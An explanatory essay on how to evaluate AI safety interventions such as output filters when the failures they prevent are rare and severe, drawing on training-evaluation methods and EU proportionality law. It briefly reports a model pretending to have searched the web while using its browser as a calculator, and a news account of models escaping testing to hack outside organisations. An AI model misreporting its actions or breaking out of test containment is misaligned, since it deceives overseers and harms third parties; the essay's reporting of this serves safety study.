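# Evaluating AI safety interventions when their failures are rare and severe

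## What makes rare, severe failures hard to measure

An AI safety intervention is anything people add to an AI system, or to the way they use it, to make its failures less frequent or less harmful. Examples include safety training for a model, a filter on its outputs, monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious use, and a course that teaches employees when to distrust an answer. Evaluating an intervention means gathering evidence about whether it works, for example by testing it before release or counting failures afterwards. Gathering evidence takes time and money, so developers, employers and regulators have to decide how much of it each intervention deserves.

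Rare, severe failures are hard to measure because a test will probably not contain one, and nobody wants to wait for one to happen in use. Common failures are fairly easy to measure because a modest test will show them. For example, a user can find within a page or two that a spelling checker misses one error in ten. Many of the failures people fear from AI systems are rare and severe, such as a chat model giving a malicious user working help with a weapon, or a software agent wiping a hospital's records.

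### A filter and its failures

Suppose a company's chat model answers 100 million requests a day. A separate program, called an output filter, reads each answer before it reaches the user and blocks it if it looks like help with a serious crime. The failure at issue is an answer that gives such help and still gets through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for Anthropic's Claude models, in which a first check that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more thorough second check.

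The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system ends in the failure. A "use" may be a request, a session or a whole task, and the rate depends on which is counted. Exposure is the number of uses over which failures can occur. The term comes from insurance, where one car insured for twelve months counts as one "car year" and three cars insured for six months count as 1.5 (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2001). The chat model's exposure is 100 million requests a day, a plausible figure given that United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's actual traffic in mid-2025 at 25 times that. Severity is the loss that one failure causes, in money, injuries or deaths.

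The residual rate is the rate of failures that still get through with the filter on. (Similarly, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines "residual risk" as the risk that remains after treatment.) The filter's effect is the difference between the failure rates with and without it.

A measured failure rate depends on the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) defines a failure as any response that the grader does not label safe and coherent, so gibberish counts along with harmful instructions. A narrower definition would give a lower rate for the same model. Competent graders also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes how the company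 retrained its model for users in distress, reports that expert clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of the responses they scored.

When failures are rare, even a grader that seldom flags harmless answers can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. On 100 million answers, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. If there are only 100 true failures, about 99% of the flags are wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

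### Expected harm

The usual way to combine these quantities is to multiply them:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Regulators and insurers also use probability and severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and NIST's definition is nearly identical. *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), an actuarial textbook, notes that the average loss per exposure, called the pure premium, equals frequency times severity. Multiplying the pure premium by the number of exposures gives the formula above.

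Suppose that the filtered model fails once in a million requests and that a failure costs $10,000 on average. At 100 million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day, with an expected harm of $1 million. But $10,000 is only an average, and most failures may do no harm while one in a thousand does nearly all the damage.

The failure rate is also an average. A rate of one in a million could mean that every request carries the same small risk, or that one request in 100,000 is of an unusual type on which the model fails a tenth of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that the second case is often closer to the truth, with much of the risk coming from the few queries most likely to produce a bad answer. Failures may also cluster in time. Broadwater treats each response as an independent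 trial, but concedes that the estimates of uncertainty may be too optimistic if responses are correlated. Correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but affects how widely it varies. If a working trick circulates among users, an average of 100 failures a day may consist of a month with almost none and then 3,000 in an afternoon.

Suppose the company tests the filter before release on 1,000 requests drawn from ordinary use. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that a test of *n* independent requests shows no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a rate of one in a million and 1,000 requests, this is 99.9%, so a filter that will fail 100 times a day shows no failures in 999 of 1,000 such tests. A filter with ten times the failure rate, or 1,000 failures a day, still shows none 99% of the time. A test with no failures does set an upper bound on the failure rate, but with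 only 1,000 requests that bound is very loose.

Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. They warn that a model may look safe in a small beta test and still give dangerous answers at full scale. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the risk-assurance company DNV, describes the same problem in ships, drones and robots. DNV observes that when failures are rare, ordinary testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful cases, and that "no failures in this sample" may mislead because the sample missed the conditions under which things go wrong.

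The inconvenience a filter causes users, by contrast, is easy to measure. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran in shadow mode (alongside the live system) on real traffic for a month and had a refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the filter in the example would block 50,000 requests a day. A sample of 100,000 requests would contain about 50 blocked requests and have a 90% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator who measures whatever is easiest to measure will therefore learn a lot about how much the filter inconveniences users but very little about how well it protects against failures.

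### Is the rate low enough, and did the filter lower it?

An evaluation of the filter can answer two different questions. Is the residual rate low enough? And did the filter lower the failure rate?

Whether a filter reduces failures is a separate question from whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable. Two invented companies, each willing to accept one failure in a million requests, illustrate the difference. At the first, which handles 100 million requests a day, the model alone fails once in 1,000 requests, and the filter reduces this to once in 10,000. A moderate test would detect this 90% reduction, but it still leaves 10,000 failures a day, a hundred times more than the company can accept. At the second, the model's training had already reduced failures to one in a million, and the filter catches none of those. The failure rate is acceptable, but the filter is useless because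 it only blocks requests that would not have caused a failure.

Measuring how often a system still fails with a filter on requires different evidence from measuring how much the filter changes the failure rate. For the first, a tester needs to run the system as it will be deployed, on roughly the mix of requests that real users send, but she doesn't need a comparison. For the second, she needs to run the same requests with the filter on and off. She can use unusually hard requests so that failures occur often enough to compare, but the results may not hold for ordinary ones.

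An estimate of how much an intervention reduced failures is hard to interpret without the rate that remains. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses to users in distress by 65% to 80% in real traffic, depending on the subject, but it does not give the remaining rate. It reports that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, which at 2.5 billion messages a day would be about 1.25 million messages. After a 65% cut, the updated model could still be mishandling one in 1,000 of those messages, or about 1,250 a day, but it could also be mishandling one in 20, or 62,500 a day.

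OpenAI also ran tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. The size of the improvement can differ too. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of responses that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%. Undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were closer, at 61% on the hard test and an estimated 65% in real traffic. A hard test may therefore give a fair estimate of an intervention's effect or overstate it, and the test result alone is not enough to tell which.

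*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite gap, because it measures how often models misbehave but not the effect of any one safeguard. The researchers, at OpenAI, took real conversations from earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real traffic once the newer model was in use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Its rates describe each model as users met it, with all its safeguards in place. Comparing the rates before and after a safeguard changed would not isolate that safeguard's effect either, because rates often moved more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next. If failures decline in the month after a company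 installs a filter, the cause may be the filter, an edit to the model's standing instructions, or a change in usage during the school holidays.

### Failures that recur and failures that may come once

So far "rare" has meant rare per request, but very different failures can have the same expected harm. At 100 million requests a day, a $10,000 failure that occurs once in a million requests has an expected harm of $1 million a day. The same is true of a $100 million failure that occurs once in 10 billion requests, or about every 100 days, and of a $100 billion failure that occurs once in 10 trillion requests, or on average once in 274 years. The company can count the $10,000 failures on the first day. It will almost certainly never see the $100 billion failure, and if it does, the measurement will come too late to be useful.

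Some failures are rare per use but happen regularly when a system is used heavily, and anyone with access to the traffic and a good enough grader can count them after release. Others may happen once or never, so there is nothing to count. Which kind a failure is depends on the number of uses as well as the failure rate. A failure with a rate of one in 10 million occurs on average ten times a day in a system with 100 million daily uses, but only about once in 27 years in a specialist tool with 1,000 daily uses.

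Counting actual failures matters most when a forecast is wrong, because the count reveals the error. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For one model they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They could trace most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live system, which engineers can fix. If the behaviour had been a catastrophe that happens once or never, they would have had no observed rate to compare with their forecast.

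The method is also much weaker for rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest drawing more heavily on conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the skew. DNV has tested a method of this type on simulated cars and drones. This helps if the testers' source material contains the dangerous situation. But a new model with new tools may fail in situations that no earlier conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues accept that reweighting old conversations would then not be enough.

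When failures are too rare to count, their probabilities have to be estimated from judgement and argument. The standard example is *Challenger*, the space shuttle lost in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, points out that the engineers who warned NASA had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that risk managers commonly use imprecise and contested figures from experts because doing nothing is also a choice. This is right, but such figures have their own weakness. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the calculation is sound. Suppose the calculation yields one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the probability of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall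 probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. At that point, checking the argument is worth far more than making the calculation more precise.

Pascal's mugging is a familiar objection to taking such small probabilities seriously. If a big enough disaster outweighs any improbability, then whoever describes the biggest disaster can forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may answer the objection for AI as a whole, but it does not help the company with the filter decide how much to spend on finding out whether a particular failure has a rate of one in 10 trillion or one in a trillion.

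Severity makes an accurate measurement more valuable, but rarity makes each test less informative. If each failure causes $100 billion in harm, those two rates correspond to expected harms of $1 million and $10 million a day. Yet if the company runs a million test requests, it has a 99.9999% chance of seeing no failures even at the higher rate.

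## How training evaluators decide how much to measure

Employers who send staff on courses face much the same problem as the company with the output filter, because they may run hundreds of courses a year and cannot study each one thoroughly. Training evaluators have therefore written explicit rules for how much to measure, with percentages and scoring sheets. The rules apply directly to one kind of AI safety intervention, a course that teaches employees when to distrust a model's answer, and an evaluator can try them on other kinds. They are based on the principle of proportionality, which holds that the effort and burden of an evaluation should match what is at stake and what the evaluation can reveal.

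### Kirkpatrick's four levels and Phillips's fifth

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick proposed evaluating courses at four levels. Reaction is whether participants liked the course, learning is what they took in, behaviour is whether they work differently afterwards, and results are what the organisation gains. In the 1970s Jack Phillips added a fifth level, return on investment, which compares the financial gain with the cost of the course.

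*The Bottom Line on ROI* (Phillips and Phillips, 2009), a workbook for government trainers, follows one course through all five levels. An employer loses $100,000 a month to unplanned absence, which runs at 9% of staff against a benchmark of 5%. Supervisors should be talking to anyone who misses work without notice, but they lack the skill and avoid the conversation, so the employer sends them on a one-day workshop. At the end of the day, the supervisors rate the workshop, with a target of 4 out of 5 (reaction), and practise the conversation in front of the trainer (learning). Three months later, they report how often they hold such conversations, with a target of 95% of unexpected absences (behaviour). After six months, the employer checks whether absence has fallen to 5% (results) and whether the savings exceed the cost of the workshop by at least 25% (return on investment).

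Evaluators tend to rank the levels by difficulty without estimating the cost of each. ROI Institute's *ROI Measurement* (2024) rates reaction as "easy", learning as "not difficult" and behaviour as only "possible". The absence example shows why. Evaluators can measure reaction with a form and learning with an exercise while everyone is still in the room. Measuring behaviour requires finding the supervisors again three months later, and measuring results also requires working out how much of the change was due to the workshop.

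That last step is called isolating the effect, and it is often done loosely. *Using return on investment to evaluate project management training* (Abudi, 2008) gives the example of a company that trains its project managers while its IT department installs a new system for tracking projects. If more projects then finish on time, either change could be the cause. Comparing the trained managers with untrained managers who use the same system would separate the two. But when the ROI Institute surveyed 246 users of its method, 57% favoured asking participants to estimate the effect themselves and 34% favoured control groups (*Updating your Evaluation Strategy Session*, 2022).

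Once the evaluator has a figure for the benefits, the rest is arithmetic:

return on investment = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs × 100%

In Abudi's worked example, the training produces $350,000 in benefits and costs $125,000. The costs include participants' salaries for time away from work and the evaluation itself. The net benefit is $225,000, which is a 180% return on the cost.

The names of the levels are safer to use than their numbers, which differ between editions. HR Magazine's *Agenda/Training & Development* (2002) calls return on investment level four. CalHR's *Measuring ROI in the Public Sector*, course materials from California's human resources department, makes "input" (attendance, hours and costs) the first level and reaction the second. The ROI Institute usually numbers inputs as level zero, and it calls behaviour "application" and results "impact".

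### How many courses to evaluate at each level

Nobody expects an employer to evaluate every course at every level. The ROI Institute publishes a suggested share of courses to evaluate at each level, alongside benchmark figures for the share organisations actually evaluate. The table gives an early version from Phillips and Phillips and a recent one from the ROI Institute's 2024 slides.

| Level | Suggested in 2009 | Benchmark reported in 2009 | Suggested in 2024 | Benchmark from 2020 |
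|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 90–100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| Learning | 40–60% | 54% | 80–90% | 70% |
| Behaviour | 30% | 31% | 30% | 49% |
| Results | 10–20% | 14.4% | 10% | 37% |
| Return on investment | 5–10% | 4.3% | 5% | 18% |

By 2020 the organisations in the benchmark were measuring results for 37% of their courses, nearly four times the suggested share. They probably measure more than most, since the ROI Institute describes them as users. For training departments in general, Phillips and Phillips put coverage in 2009 at about 10% for behaviour, 5% for results and 1% for return on investment. In an older survey by the American Society for Training and Development, which HR Magazine reprinted in 2002, 78% of companies measured reaction, 32% learning, 9% behaviour and 7% return on investment. These figures count companies that used a level at all, so they are not comparable with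 shares of courses.

ROI Institute's *Setting Your Measurement and Evaluation Goals* gives three reasons for the suggested shares: they reflect what organisations have managed to do, they fit an evaluation budget of about 3–5% of the department's spending, and top executives will generally accept them. CalHR's materials also give 3–5%, as the level towards which evaluation spending was rising among more than 200 organisations that already evaluated their courses systematically.

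These reasons, based on custom and affordability, may well be adequate for a department that wants to control its evaluation costs, but they do not show that the department will learn what it needs to know. Executives also seem to doubt that it will. In a survey of 96 chief executives that the ROI Institute cites, 8% said they currently measured the results of their spending on training, and 96% said they should. By comparison, 53% said they measured trainees' reactions, and 22% said they should.

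Setting evaluation budgets as a fixed percentage of training costs works especially badly for safety training. Suppose a hospital pays $5,000 for a one-hour course that teaches its 12 pharmacists to catch dangerous errors in the drug doses that an AI model suggests. If the hospital spends 4% of each course's cost on evaluation, it has $200 to find out whether this one works, the same amount it would have for a $5,000 course on writing better emails.

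### Which courses get the costly levels

These percentages do not determine which courses should be among the 5% or 10% that are evaluated most fully. Abudi, following the Phillips method, lists six grounds for extending a course's evaluation to results and return on investment: a long life cycle, a link to the organisation's goals, executive interest in the evaluation, high cost, visibility throughout the organisation, and a sizeable audience. The list does not include how severe the consequences would be if the course failed.

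Later versions of the list also omit severity. Phillips and Phillips give eight criteria and report what share of 235 users applied each. Cost came first at 52%, followed by importance to strategic objectives (50%), executive interest (48%) and visibility (45%), while only 6% considered the size of the audience. The ROI Institute's 2022 workbook has nine criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. *Delivering Results that Executives Will Love* (Phillips, 2023) shortens the list to projects that are important, perhaps expensive, connected to strategy and highly visible, and whose results somebody wants to see. An evaluator could still count severity as part of "important".

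Suppose the hospital uses the nine criteria from 2022 to score both its pharmacy course and a year-long leadership programme for senior managers. The scores are invented, but they follow the workbook's definitions, in which 1 means a course is one-off, cheap or little noticed, and 5 means the opposite.

| Criterion | Pharmacy course | Leadership programme |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | 1 | 5 |
| Link to operational objectives | 4 | 3 |
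| Link to strategic objectives | 2 | 5 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 |
| Audience size | 1 | 3 |
| Visibility | 1 | 5 |
| Investment of time | 1 | 5 |
| Management interest | 2 | 5 |
| Quality of data collection | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 40 |

The leadership programme scores much higher, although the worst it can do is waste money and time, whereas a pharmacist who misses a tenfold overdose may kill a patient. Managers are most likely to take a strong interest in the pharmacy course after a patient has died. If they do, and the hospital's strategy mentions patient safety, the course gains six points but still reaches only half the leadership programme's score.

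The last criterion makes this worse by scoring a course 5 if good processes exist for collecting data and 1 if very little data is available. This helps evaluators avoid fruitless studies, but rare failures by definition produce very little data. A course meant to prevent them therefore loses points for being hard to evaluate, even if a great deal depends on whether it works.

The Phillips criteria make better sense for the courses they were written for. If a course on time management does nothing, the employer has lost the fee and the staff's time, so the cost of the course is a fair measure of what is at stake. With a safety course, the employer stands to lose far more than the fee, and the price of the course is almost no guide to how much. The ROI Institute's 2022 workbook does address serious harms, with sample objectives such as cutting infant mortality by 10% a year and malaria by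 17%. But these harms happen often enough to count, and the workbook treats them as outcomes to measure. It doesn't suggest that courses aimed at them should get priority for evaluation.

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluating public policy, comes closer to what a safety evaluator needs. Its May 2026 edition says that all policies, programmes and projects should have a proportionate evaluation. For an intervention that is low-risk, well-evidenced and low-priority, light monitoring is probably enough. A substantial evaluation is typically for interventions with a high profile, a high cost, high potential for learning, or high levels of uncertainty or risk, "including possible negative consequences". (Proportionality is also a test in European law, where it has a more exact meaning.)

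By these criteria, there is a much stronger case for evaluating the pharmacy course. It is meant to prevent deaths, and few people have studied how to train pharmacists to distrust an AI model, so there is a lot to learn. It may even meet the cost criterion, because the UK Government tells evaluators of a pilot to count the full cost of rolling the policy out. If a health service plans to give the $5,000 course at 400 hospitals, the relevant cost is $2 million.

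The guidance has no weights or thresholds, so evaluators must still use their judgement to decide how much to measure. It also treats uncertainty and risk as one criterion, although risk can be high when uncertainty is low. For example, a safeguard against a deadly failure may already have decades of good evidence behind it, so another large study would add little. The need for more measurement is more obvious for a new safeguard against the same failure that has no such evidence.

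### Can a cheap measurement stand in for an expensive one?

Evidence suggests that employers can't tell whether a course improved people's work by asking whether they liked it. In *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) saw very little reason to believe that liking a course reveals much about what people learned, how they behaved later or what the organisation gained. They cited two earlier studies that found no real relationship between people's reactions and these three outcomes: a 1989 study by Alliger and Janak, and a 1997 meta-analysis that Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1999) also issued as a technical report, *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations among Training Criteria*.

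The 2003 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that training had similar average effects on reaction (0.60 standard deviations), learning (0.63), behaviour (0.62) and results (0.62). Similar averages can occur even when the measures are uncorrelated, so they don't show that a course that does well in the classroom also improves business results. If half of all courses were popular and useless and the other half were unpopular and useful, the average effects on reaction and results could be identical, and choosing courses by reaction questionnaire would still favour the wrong ones.

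The averages also come from different sets of studies, with 234 estimates for learning and only 26 for results. Employers may choose to measure results for courses that they expect to do well. Grossman (2011) reports that effect sizes are substantially smaller for later behaviour than for learning. OpenAI's retrained model likewise improved more on the hard test of conversations about psychosis and mania than in real traffic.

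Defenders of the ladder can reply that evaluators are asking the wrong questions. A comfortable room and an amusing trainer have little to do with later work, but the relevance of the material and the participant's intention to use it may matter. The ROI Institute marks six such items in its 2022 workbook, including "I will use the concepts and materials from this program", and says that they "will usually correlate with application". The claim is plausible, but the workbook gives no figures to support it. The claim also concerns only the step from reaction to behaviour. A pharmacist may intend to double-check the model's doses, and do so for months, without ever meeting the error that the course was about.

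A better defence of the lower levels is that they can explain a disappointing result, even if they don't correlate with results across courses. *Level 5*, a chapter on return on investment, reports Kirkpatrick's advice to start with reaction for every course and work upwards, and his view that organisations make a mistake when they start with behaviour or results. Phillips and Phillips likewise tell evaluators to collect data at the lower levels whenever they measure a higher one. If absence does not fall after the workshop, the employer will want to know whether the supervisors dismissed it, failed to learn the skill, or learned it and never held the conversations, because each problem calls for a different remedy.

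This defence works only when there is a result to explain. If the failure is too rare to appear at the results level, the evaluator has to use the lower levels to predict results, which is the use the evidence supports least.

### The ladder applied to an output filter

The company with the output filter from the earlier example could work through the same levels in order. At the reaction level, it would ask users whether the filter gets in their way and count complaints about blocked answers. This costs little but doesn't measure the filter's effect on crime. At the learning level, it would test the filter on harmful and harmless answers that experts have already labelled, and count how many it sorts correctly. The company can do this in an afternoon, before release.

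Measuring at the behaviour level is harder because the company has to find out what the filter does with live traffic, where people disguise their requests and change their approach when one is blocked. The company has to search the answers that got through for those that should have been blocked, and most of what a grader flags will be false alarms. With enough effort, it can still learn something within weeks.

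At the results level, the company would ask whether fewer people suffered serious crimes because of the filter. Training evaluators expect to see results within months. Abudi's example allows three months after the trained managers complete their projects, and the absence workshop allows six. Whether that is long enough for the filter depends on the failure. A failure that happens 100 times a day happens about 9,000 times in three months, so if the company can recognise the failures, it can easily tell whether the filter has halved them.

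Now take the $100 million failure, and suppose that it happens on average once every 100 days without the filter and once every 200 days with it. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none in a 90-day follow-up is 64% with the filter and 41% without it. A quiet quarter is therefore weak evidence that the filter works. For a failure that happens once in 274 years, a quiet quarter is practically certain either way. (Airlines have the same difficulty with cockpit crew training, because crashes are so rare.)

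Besides being rare, the harm happens outside the company. An employer keeps its own absence records, but a model developer may never find out that somebody used one of its answers in a crime, or may find out years later from a court case. The most popular way to isolate the effect of training is to ask participants to estimate it. That won't help here either, because the people best placed to say whether the filter stopped a crime are the ones who were planning it.

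Return on investment depends on results, so it fails too, and the rules of the Phillips method make it likely to understate benefits. Phillips and Phillips tell evaluators to avoid extreme data items, to assume no improvement where they have no data, and to count only the first year of benefits for short-term solutions. These rules are meant to stop trainers from claiming credit for one lucky sale or for gains that may never arrive, which is sensible for ordinary courses.

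For rare disasters, the same caution can make an excellent investment look like a waste. Suppose a $50,000 intervention reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is $1 million a year, for an expected return of 1,900%. An evaluator who follows one site with the intervention and one without it for a year has a 97% chance of seeing no accident at either. She would then record benefits of zero and a return of −100%. In the other 3% of cases, at least one site has an accident, but she has been told to leave out extreme items such as a $100 million loss. The ROI Institute's 2024 version of this rule is firmer: "Extreme data are omitted."

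The UK Government's *Magenta Book* is more realistic about what an evaluator can observe. It warns that experiments and similar comparisons are less feasible when the expected effect is small or builds up slowly, when samples are too small, or when many other factors come between the intervention and the outcome. Most of this applies to the filter. The guidance calls for a large evaluation when an intervention is risky and new, but it also implies that the most convincing kind of evaluation may not be feasible in that case.

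Its alternative is theory-based evaluation. The evaluator sets out the chain of events by which the intervention is supposed to work, and why each step might not happen. She then gathers evidence on each step and tries to rule out other explanations for the outcome. For the filter, the chain might be: (1) a person with criminal intent asks the model for help, (2) the model would have given a useful answer, (3) the filter blocks it, (4) the person does not get equally good help elsewhere, and (5) without that help, the person does not carry out the crime. The company can test the second and third steps in its own laboratory. It could gather evidence on the fourth by asking specialists to look for the same information elsewhere. The fifth depends on what criminals do when they can't get the help they want, which the company knows very little about.

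This improves on waiting for disasters, because a failure at any one step shows that the filter will not help. Sound evidence for the early steps is weaker evidence that the filter will help. It may block 99 in 100 dangerous answers in the laboratory but prevent few crimes if most of the people it stops find what they want with a search engine. Even according to the guidance, theory-based methods typically do not produce a single number for the impact, which the company needs to calculate a return on investment.

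## How European law weighs the burden of an AI evaluation

The UK guidance tells evaluators to be proportionate but lets them decide what that means in each case. In the European Union, proportionality is a binding legal test that limits what a regulator may demand. This matters for AI because, since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate them for systemic risks. These are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

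*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the legal test into a method for deciding how much evaluation a regulator can justify requiring. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, cautions in its announcement, *New paper in Science* (2026), that the paper does not commit the AI Office to anything.

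### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it contributes consistently to a legitimate aim, necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators have some discretion when whether a measure meets these tests depends on complex technical evidence that a court could not judge better in hindsight.

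Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to each evaluation that a regulator might require. A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk, and they suggest four criteria for judging this:

- **Realistic:** it reflects the conditions in which people will use the model.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
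- **Specific:** it concerns the risk in question.
- **Rigorous:** it follows the standards of measurement science, so its results are valid and repeatable.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the criteria can conflict. For example, testing the output filter on unusually dangerous requests makes the test more sensitive but less realistic.

An evaluation is "necessary" here if no other evaluation gives at least as much information for a lower burden. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, because it doesn't imply that somebody must run the evaluation. In an invented example, engineers compare five tests of the filter by planting weaknesses in a copy of it and counting how many each test finds.

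| Test | Cost | Planted weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| A | €2,000 | 10% |
| B | €10,000 | 40% |
| C | €80,000 | 60% |
| D | €50,000 | 70% |
| E | €400,000 | 90% |

If the regulator sets the minimum at 20%, test A is unsuitable. Test C is unnecessary because test D finds more with less burden. Tests B, D and E remain, and each is necessary because no less burdensome test gives as much information. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier. Balancing means choosing one of these three tests, where more information always comes with a higher burden.

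Besides money, Mougan and colleagues count intrusiveness as part of the burden, such as interrupting a service or giving outsiders access to sensitive parts of a model. They also separate the cost of developing an evaluation from the cost of running it, which matters because a company can reuse a test on later models.

To choose among B, D and E, the regulator considers the model's risk profile, meaning the probability and severity of the harm it could cause and the confidence in those estimates. Before estimates exist, the regulator can use early signs such as the model's training data or its likely number of users. It also considers what the company can afford, since test E is a trivial expense for a large developer but might ruin a start-up. Constraints a company has imposed on itself count for less, so an announced launch date is a weak argument against a three-week test.

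Adjusting for a company's size is fair to the company but doesn't protect the people at risk. If a start-up's model can help someone build a weapon, a failure is just as severe as one involving a large company's model. For a start-up with a small budget, offering free testing or limiting the model's release is better than accepting weaker evidence.

### From a cheap screening test to a realistic one

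Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a malicious user who wants a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing test suites in which a model must find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws, information that no real attacker could rely on having. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so it can distinguish between models of middling ability, but it requires testers to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation on a larger and more varied set of flaws. The larger set makes its results statistically stronger, but CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three.

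No suite makes the others redundant, so all three are on the frontier. Mougan and colleagues suggest using them in tiers. The regulator might first require HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the flawed code. A model that clearly fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed without it, and testing can end there. Success with that much help is only weak evidence of danger, so the next step is BountyBench or CyberGym. Testers also move up a tier if a result is inconclusive, and they continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate.

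Running a cheap test first can save a lot of money. Suppose the cheap test costs €10,000 per model, the realistic one costs €400,000, and a regulator has ten models to check. Giving all ten the realistic test would cost €4 million. If all ten take the cheap test first and only the two that pass go on to the realistic one, the total is €900,000.

The savings are smaller for the most capable models, which will probably pass the cheap test. The paper's account of burden covers interference with the developer's business, infrastructure and users, but omits the harm a realistic hacking test can do to outsiders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. A regulator that requires such a test should count the risk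 of an escape as part of the burden, along with the cost of containing the model.

### Why the tiered rule is weaker for rare failures

The tiered rule was designed for capabilities, where failing an easy test can rule out success on a harder one. A person who cannot lift 20 kilograms will not lift 100. This reasoning doesn't apply to rare failures, because a filter that blocks 1,000 dangerous requests in a row may still let through the next one. Similarly, a software agent that has tidied a hospital's records correctly 1,000 times may still delete them later.

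Some invented figures show the size of the difference. Suppose 95% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones fail an easy hacking test. A harmless model is then 19 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, so failure is strong evidence that a model is harmless. By contrast, a clean result on the earlier test of 1,000 ordinary requests is only about 1% more likely with a filter that fails once in a million requests than with one that fails ten times as often.

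Mougan and colleagues could reply that a regulator should never use such a short test as a first tier, because it is not sensitive enough to be suitable. This is right, and it follows from their own criteria. But a test long enough to distinguish the two filters may cost nearly as much as a full evaluation, which removes much of the appeal of starting with a cheap test.

Short tests are still useful for finding bad safeguards. If a company can accept one failure in a million requests and its filter fails three times in the first 1,000 ordinary ones, it can reject the filter. For rare failures, the tiered rule should therefore be the reverse of the rule in the hacking case. Evaluators can stop if a safeguard fails the short test, but should use a harder test if it passes.

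The original rule also works as long as the failure depends on a capability the model lacks. If a model knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner, it hardly matters how often its filter fails. Once the model has that knowledge, safety depends on the filter, and another chemistry test won't measure how often the filter lets a harmful answer through. Capability screening is even less useful for accidents. Any agent that can manage a hospital's records can also delete them, so safety depends on how often it does.

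### Precaution and the missing measure of information

The precautionary principle, also binding in EU law, lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. Mougan and colleagues reconcile the principle with proportionality, which might seem to conflict with it because almost any test looks justified when the harm is bad enough. When balancing, they give considerable weight to continuing evaluation until testers are adequately confident, so uncertainty about a severe risk justifies a heavier burden.

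This makes sense if more testing would reduce the uncertainty. If a company is unsure whether its model can exploit a software flaw, another month of testing with a better test suite may settle the question. But for the failure that happens once in 10 trillion requests, another million tests would leave the company about as uncertain as before. If it had to keep testing until it reached adequate confidence, it might never finish. Such tests would also be unlikely to meet the condition of suitability, because they provide so little information.

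In that case, precaution is a better reason to limit the harm than to run more tests of the same kind. The company could restrict who may use the model, add a second safeguard that fails for different reasons, or delay release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said more bluntly that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

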